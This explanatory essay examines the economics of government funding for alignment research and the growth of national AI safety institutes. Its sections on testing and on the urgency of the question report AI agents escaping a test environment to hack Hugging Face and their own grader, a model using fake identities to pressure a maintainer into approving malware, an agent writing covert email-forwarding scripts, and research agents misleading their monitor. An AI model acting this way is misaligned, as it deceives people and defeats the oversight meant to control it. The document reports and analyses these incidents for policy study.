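# Government funding of alignment research and the network of national AI safety institutes

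## Alignment, superintelligence and the first government institutes

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The term also refers to research on that problem. Companies, universities and non-profit organisations do most of this research. Since 2023 governments have also taken part, through grants and national institutes, which are state-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for safety. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and a year later institutes from several countries formed an international network. Whether a government should pay for alignment research, and whether institutes in different countries could share the results, depends a good deal on what the research involves. It differs from regulating AI systems and from testing them, which is the work most of the institutes began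 with.

### A high score and the wrong goal

Developers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train it. The system produces an action or an answer, a scoring rule gives that output a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds the system scores well. But the score records only what happened on the training tasks, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour there. ("Goal" means no more than the outcome that a system's actions reliably steer towards. It implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.)

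Suppose a developer trains a program to play a video game in which a character runs through an obstacle course and picks up a coin. In every training level the coin is at the far right, and the program learns to reach it nearly every time. The developer then moves the coin to the middle of the course. The character jumps over the obstacles as skillfully as before, but it passes the coin and stops at the right-hand wall. "Run to the right" and "get the coin" earned identical scores in training, so the developer could not have told from the scores which of the two the program had learned. Lauro Langosco and colleagues got this result in a similar experiment in 2022. It is a failure of alignment, and not just a weak program, because the program kept its skill when the level changed.

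*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar gap in today's language models. Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Introducing Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin summarises him as claiming that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

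The difficulty grows with the capability of the system. A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, and nobody has built one. The developer of the coin game can see the program fail and train it again, but developers might not be able to do either with a superintelligent system. People might be unable to tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one, and a system better than them at planning and computer security might be hard to switch off.

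AI researchers disagree about how worried to be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and argues this at length in *The Problem* (2024). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the fear of an unstoppable takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, and so of what people read and hear. Evan Hubinger, a lead safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to do so, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

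US government usage has meanwhile made the meaning of "superintelligence" less clear. An executive order of late September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Pending a review, the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*), so it covers far less capable systems than the researchers' term does. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses the term in a third sense, for persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts in several respects and may soon do so in all (Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*). The confusion has practical effects. In November 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that "SI" might be behind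 a series of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft. Investigations have instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

### Research, testing and regulation

The coin game also shows the difference between three activities that governments often fund under one another's names. Evaluation means testing a model to measure its capabilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards, such as by moving the coin to see what the program does. Alignment research would look for a training method that would have given the program the right goal. Regulation could be a law against selling programs that fail the coin test.

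Evaluation can reveal that a system is misaligned, but correcting it takes further work on the model. In the summer of 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to break into a simulated computer network. After its early attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person, the maintainer of a software project, into approving malware. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model very difficult to redirect, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave like this.

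Researchers at RESI, the non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, observe that tests are crucial for finding failures but cannot show that important classes of problem are absent. A program that finds the coin in a thousand positions may still miss it in the next. RESI promotes an alternative, safety guarantees that designers can analyse before a system goes into use, but testing has this limit whether or not that alternative works.

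The national institutes nonetheless started with testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that have no regulatory powers and centre their work on safety evaluations. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments also considered alignment from the beginning. The Bletchley Declaration, which they signed at a British summit in November 2023, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of frontier AI.

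Alignment is less clearly part of what the institutes then did. Araujo and colleagues list the activities of seven such bodies as of 2024. They list evaluations for six of them but do not mention alignment by name for any. Some alignment work may fall under "research", which in their account covers the science of testing, foundational safety research and efforts to build up the field. A government that announces money for "AI safety research" may therefore be funding a great deal of alignment work or almost none.

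Regulation adds to the confusion, because a law can rely on evaluations and one body can both evaluate and regulate. The European Union's AI Office tests models and also regulates the European market. UK AISI has no regulatory authority, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that it is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister announced a declaration in favour of mandatory tests before release, with a legal bar on systems that fail them. Such a law could keep a misaligned model off the market, but developers would still need alignment research to provide a method for building one that passes.

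### Who does the research

The companies that build frontier models have their own alignment and safety teams. Hubinger works on one at Anthropic, and Saachi Jain leads OpenAI's safety systems group. Unlike outside researchers, these teams can study unreleased models and change how the company trains them. Their employers also have a commercial interest in releasing products, though this does not always conflict with safety. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

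One of the better-known university groups is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, directed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The non-profits vary more in approach. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail completely. RESI's founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, hope to define "safe" precisely enough that a design can be checked against the definition, as cryptographers did with "secure". Other non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, mostly run independent tests of how companies' models behave.

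State bodies are the newest entrants to alignment research. Britain's AI Security Institute lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on, alongside its evaluations, and has more than 100 technical staff, including its testers. (Control here means keeping a system contained even if it is misaligned.) The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), has leaned towards testing and standards, but Christiano was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He had earlier worked at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Careers like his bring rare expertise into government, but they also mean that the state's specialists may have worked for AI companies a few years earlier or may join them a few years later.

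### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems are becoming able to work alone for longer. METR (2026) estimates the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which implies growth of about seventeenfold a year. An earlier version of METR's task set gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, so the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. At either rate, researchers who need several years to develop an alignment method will be applying it to systems very unlike the ones they started with.

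In July 2026 such systems did serious damage outside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. It had lowered some of their guardrails for the test and ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to compromise the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side on 19 July and published a notice of the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research prototype.

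OpenAI's later technical report called the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. Russell says the agents went to another company for information that would help them in the exam. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that they tried to break into the system that was grading them. This looks much like the coin game at a larger scale, in that a high mark was a proxy for what the examiners cared about. Associated Press notes that industry critics attribute many such episodes to poor security at the companies. The critics have a point, since OpenAI had asked for hacking and then failed to isolate the test environment, but better isolation would not have changed what the agents were disposed to do. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, lacking mainly the treatment of humans as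 obstacles and the ambition to take over fully. Those differences are large enough that the break-in is much weaker evidence that any system seeks power than it is that present training can leave capable systems indifferent to boundaries, for which it is good evidence.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during tests, and by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Such counts also rise when more people use agents and more journalists watch them, so they are a rough guide at best. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that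 one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was safety training meant to make models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that a model reads).

Some forecasts are much more pessimistic. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he says no such estimate is based on a quantitative model.

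### Chronology

Araujo and colleagues give dates for the first institutes. EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* gives the date of the American institute's first name change. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from 12 October 2026, uses the institute's name from after its second change.

- November 2023: AI Safety Institute (United Kingdom); US AI Safety Institute.
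- February 2024: Japan AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science.
- November 2024: International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- June 2025: the American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).
- December 2025: the network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
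- By October 2026: US CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

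## Why companies may spend too little on alignment

AI companies already pay for a good deal of alignment research, and none of them wants to sell a product that it cannot control. The case for public money therefore depends on whether companies left to themselves would still do too little. The usual argument that they would comes from economics, and it does not assume that anyone at the firms is reckless. Alignment knowledge is largely a public good, and a firm captures only part of its value. Most of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders, and competition penalises a firm that slows down.

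### Costs inside the firm, benefits outside it

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who have not paid for it. Street lighting is the textbook example, and a published training method also fits. If a developer worked out how to make the program in the coin game go after the coin and published the method, every other developer could use it without leaving the first with any less. Something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety topic and became standard practice in the industry. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built on a dataset of 323 events, counts 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

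A firm that keeps an alignment method secret gets more of its value and so has more reason to pay for the research, but the method then does nothing to improve its rivals' models. Some findings also concern the quirks of a single model and would be of little use to anyone else.

A firm that does publish gets something back, such as a better product and a good name. It cannot send a bill to the customers of its rivals, or to bystanders, for making them safer. Those bystanders also bear most of the cost when things go wrong. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, call such costs negative global externalities, since misuse and accidents in one country can do damage in others. In the July break-in, OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face had the intruders. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it,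 making the disaster ten times larger costs the shareholders nothing extra. (In the very worst case the executives would die along with everyone else. That gives them a strong reason for care, though still a much weaker one than the interests of eight billion people would justify.)

Competition makes this worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which they might all prefer a slower race but any developer that slows down alone falls behind. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Spending more on safety does not have to slow a lab down, however. In a model by the economist Li Gan (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), a lab can take extra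 computing power for safety research from serving customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capability research, which delays them. Either way, the lab gives up computing power that a less careful rival can still use for customers or capability research.

Promises made inside a company are easy to abandon under this pressure. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20 per cent of its compute over four years. It disbanded the team the following May, after the two leaders left. The more recent delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary, since a leading firm accepted a commercial penalty.

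### How much research is enough

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard condition for the right amount of a public good in 1954. Let G be the amount of research, C′(G) the cost of one more unit of it, and Bᵢ′(G) the value of that unit to party i. Since everyone can use the same research at once, society should add up what the unit is worth to each of them, and should keep funding research until the sum has fallen to the cost:

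B₁′(G) + B₂′(G) + … + Bₙ′(G) = C′(G)

A firm acting alone counts only its own benefit from alignment research. It stops adding research where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, Bᵢ′(G) = C′(G). Because each extra unit of research normally brings less benefit than the one before, the firm stops before reaching the amount that would be best for everyone combined.

A hypothetical project costs $10 million and can only be funded in full or not at all. It is worth $4 million to each of five firms and $200 million to the public. Samuelson's condition is then met if the total benefit exceeds the cost, which it does, at $220 million. No firm would pay $10 million to gain $4 million, but a consortium of all five would fund the project, because each firm would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead.

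The consortium could still fail. Three firms could fund the whole project at about 3.3 million each and still gain, so the other two do best by staying out and using the results. If all five reason this way, nobody pays. A contract that takes effect only when all five have signed would solve this, provided they trust one another enough to negotiate it.

If the project were worth only 1 million to each firm, the consortium would be paying 10 million for 5 million of benefit, and no contract between the firms could make that worthwhile for them. The project would still be worth 205 million in total, but only a government or a philanthropist willing to act on the public's behalf would fund it.

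One existing consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, which has an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees. One is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and another is working on detecting biological threats. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, so the grants to all 11 would cover a little over an hour of that spending.

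### Marking one's own work

A separate argument for public research would hold even if companies spent the right amount on alignment. A company that studies the safety of its own model also decides whether to sell it. Its staff choose which failures to look for, when the evidence is good enough and what to publish. Even if they are honest, they may share the assumptions that went into the model.

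Some people in the companies accept this. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, says that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She was explaining why OpenAI supports the Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the programme's roughly £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so about a fifth of the money for this independent research comes from a company whose models the researchers may criticise.

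Philanthropy has a similar problem. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the small-grants platform Manifund, suspects that two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are "pretty leveraged into AI". If he is right, their money could also shrink just when AI valuations do. Tax revenue depends less on how particular companies perform. But governments have their own reasons to go easy on a national champion, and public funding is more independent only to the extent that a government keeps its distance from the companies.

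### What companies, donors and governments spend

Nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on alignment. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, but gives no separate figure for safety. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications by topic. Because this method counts papers rather than spending, it will overstate safety's share of research at a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability research secret.

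The figures for philanthropy are better. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the largest donor (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. This money covers technical safety, security and building up the field, so alignment gets only part of it. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers, has estimates for the other donors too:

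| Donor | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

Including the smaller donors, the total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are imprecise. They include some money twice because one donor gives through another, Longview's 2026 figure is its first-half figure doubled, and the bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own.

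Government spending is harder to estimate. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $159 million for UK AISI, $74 million for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million for Canada and about $20 million each for the US National Science Foundation and Australia. These add up to about $310 million, but the total covers several years and includes UK AISI's testing as well as its research.

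Philanthropy almost certainly still gives more than governments do, although the same history concludes that government money overtook it around 2023. That comparison counts only itemised grants and leaves out donors' overall totals. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million across 2024 and 2025, more than the $335 million that the dataset records from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026.

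None of these totals proves that spending is too low. Under Samuelson's condition, spending is too low only if the next project would be worth more to everyone combined than it costs, and a field can be small because it has run out of such projects.

### Would the money come anyway?

One objection is that companies must align their products to sell them. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or leaks their files, and a company that fixes such faults before its rivals do will win business. Companies adopted training with human feedback without any government paying them to, which supports this objection.

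But the commercial motive is strongest for faults that customers can see. Buyers of the program in the coin game would not have noticed its fault until somebody moved the coin. A fault that appears only in rare situations, or only in systems more capable than today's, costs a company nothing this year. Buyers are not very demanding even about companies' current practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and this has not driven any of them out of business. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its index grades companies' conduct, which is not quite the same as how well aligned their models are. The objection therefore only narrows the case for public money to work that won't help companies sell products soon.

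Public money may also displace private money. In the first version of the example above, a government that paid the 10 million would save the consortium 10 million and add no research. In the second version, it would displace nothing, because the firms would not have paid anyway. A government can therefore limit this displacement by choosing projects with little value to any firm, or by asking firms to match its grants. Displacing philanthropy is harder to avoid, because philanthropists look for the same neglected projects that a government should. Their giving has risen steeply while governments were also spending more, so there is no sign of wholesale displacement, but nobody can say how much they would have given if governments had spent less.

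Public money would displace less private safety funding in China than elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work there has almost no money, partly because charity rules make independent organisations hard to fund. The government is therefore left to lead this work.

### Is talent the real limit?

A billion dollars a year is of limited use if there are too few people to fund. Coefficient Giving writes that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the same shortage at Anthropic. Some years ago Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A new public programme might therefore only hire researchers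 away from the companies, and Ho and colleagues doubt that this would be worthwhile.

Funding produces talent eventually, but training a researcher takes years, and the field may not have much time. Funding pays for doctoral places, salaries that compete with those at AI companies, and the compute that even good researchers need. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

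The newer reply is that AI systems could do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures that already have benchmarks (standard scored tests). They include deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants).

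For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model so that it failed less. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores so that a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. The agents could read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden to see whether the improvements carried over.

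They did carry over for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the human ideas closed 20 per cent. Starting the agents off with a human idea made no clear difference.

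An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest between humans and agents was unfair. The humans had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' winning result was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. The more serious limit is that every task came with a benchmark, and nobody has a benchmark for a failure that hasn't been seen yet. The study first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

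The agents also cheated, which a monitoring program confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may have missed cases, so the rate is best treated as a minimum.

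*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts that people will miss systematic errors when they have to judge AI agents' alignment research without a benchmark. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are worst at catching. Its mistakes may not look like human ones, its arguments may be too hard for people to follow, and many copies of one model are likely to be wrong in the same way. Combining their results could produce a confident but false safety assessment.

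The talent objection therefore still applies, but in a changed form. Labour is becoming cheap for problems that somebody has already turned into a test, but people who can devise tests for new failures and check research that no test can settle are scarce. A public funder could reasonably spend on these people first and buy AI agents' time by the hour. It would be buying that time from the companies, which somewhat weakens the independence argument.

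### Faster capabilities and too little time

Alignment research can speed up AI development. A model that does what people ask is more useful, and human feedback helped turn language models into products that could attract investment. An automated researcher that raises safety scores could probably raise other scores if given different benchmarks. Gan finds that committing compute to safety before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

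Some alignment research also makes models more capable. Companies can generally profit from such work, so they tend to fund it without help. A government that funds only projects with little private value will avoid much of the risk of advancing capabilities, but not all of it, because a method's commercial use sometimes becomes clear only later. Whether states can safely share alignment methods is a separate question.

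Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have a more radical objection to relying on research. They think the field is too immature, and the problem too hard, for anyone to solve it before superintelligence arrives, and that alignment needs more time, potentially decades. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs down to a hundredth of that limit. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required about four times the limit. One country could not gain enough time by pausing alone, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

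METR's doubling times partly support this objection, as does a concern that Chen and colleagues raise about their own approach. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Failures that emerge only over days of independent work would take far longer to study, so alignment might fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Safety research can still reduce the risk. In Gan's baseline case, where development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting compute early from customers to safety research cuts the chance to 51 per cent. When the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody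 knows. A 51 per cent chance of catastrophe would also be a good reason to want a halt lasting decades, but the model does not cover one because it caps how long a regulator may delay any capability.

But a halt that lasts until superintelligence is safe to build can end only if somebody works out how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A government that withheld research money until that will existed would, for now, have neither the agreement nor the research.

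## Why one country would pay for research that benefits all

A government can fund research that companies leave undone because it can tax everyone in the country who benefits, but no authority can tax all the countries that benefit. If Denmark paid for a method that stops AI systems from learning the wrong goal, and published it, Brazil and Japan would be as safe as if they had paid too. Danish taxpayers would bear the whole cost, though Danes would make up less than 0.1% of the people protected. A finance minister who considers only the national interest may prefer to wait for another country to pay. According to the research group AI Impacts (2016), states supply many global public goods only in part or not at all because there is no world government.

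Rivalry makes it more tempting to wait for other countries to pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each state fears that while it pays for safety, its competitors will spend on offensive capabilities or economic advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not doing the same. This worry about slowing developers applies less to research, which need not slow them.

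### Three ways to add up effort

How badly free-riding hurts depends on how the separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the largest effort counts, and sometimes only the smallest. Suppose that three countries put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort:

| What counts | Result | If the smallest contributor adds 1 | If the largest contributor adds 1 |
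|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Best single effort | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied the same distinction to states. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one country with a good enough missile. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it.

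Countries are least tempted to free-ride when the weakest effort determines the result for everyone, because a country that holds back also reduces its own benefit. When only the best effort counts, everyone except the leader can stop without changing the result. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder in the weakest-effort case, and worse in the best-effort case, than when the result depends on the sum of all efforts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

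Barrett is more hopeful about best efforts, because a single country may gain more than the entire cost. If an asteroid mission costs $10 billion and is worth $30 billion to each of two countries, either would gain $20 billion by paying for it alone. But it would gain $30 billion if the other paid, and in a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) observes that leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that can afford it. Alignment research has no known cost and, unlike an asteroid mission, no agreed deadline.

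### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Finding an alignment method looks most like the best-effort case. Once one team has found a training method that reliably gives the program in the coin game the right goal, a second team that finds the same method adds little. AI Impacts put the technical part of the problem in this class, along with asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at solving it, but only if they were not racing one another.

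The comparison with asteroids fails in one way that matters to smaller countries. Nobody knows which team will succeed, so a modest programme may still be the one that does. If it has a probability p of finding a method, and everyone else together has a probability q, it raises the world's chance of success by p(1 − q), provided that the two are independent. If q is one half, the programme adds half as much as it would alone. The more its ideas overlap with everyone else's, the less it adds. Research also accumulates, so even a team that never finds the method may produce a result that another team needs.

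Adoption is closer to the weakest-effort case, since one developer that ignores a good method could cause a disaster for everybody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by researchers from several countries, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. Most countries are not yet a source of this risk, because nobody there can train a frontier model. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the United States and China together have around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity.

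A large country such as the United States may therefore find the research worth paying for even if nobody else contributes. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged", a term from Mancur Olson that Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI. The country can also require its own developers to adopt the results, but it cannot require its rival's developers to do so.

A middle-sized country can afford a serious alignment effort of its own or a contribution to another country's, as Canada and Australia have made to the British-led Alignment Project. A small country cannot outspend the leaders and does best to back an idea they have neglected or to join a common fund. Countries of either size have few or no AI developers at home, so they can do little about adoption through domestic legislation and have to persuade foreign developers or bargain with them.

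### A break-even calculation

How much good would a national programme have to do to be worth its cost to that nation alone? Take a hypothetical country of 10 million people that values each life at $5 million when it decides on things like road safety. Its citizens' lives are then worth $50 trillion in total. A programme costing $100 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by

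$100 million ÷ (10 million × $5 million) = 0.000002, or 2 in a million.

Put differently, the programme has to save 20 of the country's own people on average, which at $5 million each is worth $100 million.

The threshold is lower for a larger country, because the same research protects more of its citizens. For a country of 340 million people that values each life at $10 million, about the figure American agencies use, the same programme breaks even at 0.03 in a million. A little altruism also lowers the threshold considerably. If the small country gave each foreigner's life a hundredth of the weight of a citizen's, it would in effect count another 80 million people, and its threshold would fall to about 0.2 in a million.

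Nobody can measure a reduction of two in a million in a risk for which expert estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, so the minister has reason to be suspicious of how easy it sounds. If the risk is 1 per cent, the minister has to believe that $100 million will remove one five-thousandth of it, and no trial could test that. A programme that sped up AI development might raise the risk by the same amount, and nobody could measure that either. The calculation also works for any project whose supporters can describe how it might prevent extinction, so the minister cannot use it to choose between such projects.

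The threshold also depends on the value placed on a life. At $1 million per life, it is 10 in a million. A stricter test compares the research with other uses of the money. If the country's health service could save a life for $100,000, then $100 million spent there would save 1,000 people, and the research would have to cut the risk by 100 in a million to match that.

Whether the research is worth paying for also depends on what others fund. A programme that would just break even if nobody else were looking for an alignment method would be worth half its cost if others had an even chance of finding one. It would be worth even less if it led them to spend less.

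The calculation is still useful for showing that research can be worth paying for even if a government neither cares about the distant future nor thinks catastrophe is likely. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks than governments now undertake.

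### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much spending would be best, and not just whether a given programme breaks even. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Humanity faces a single danger of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. If people spend x, the chance of extinction is

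δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. At the best x, the next dollar is worth as much spent on lowering risk as on consumption.

In the baseline δ₀ is 1 per cent and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

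| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

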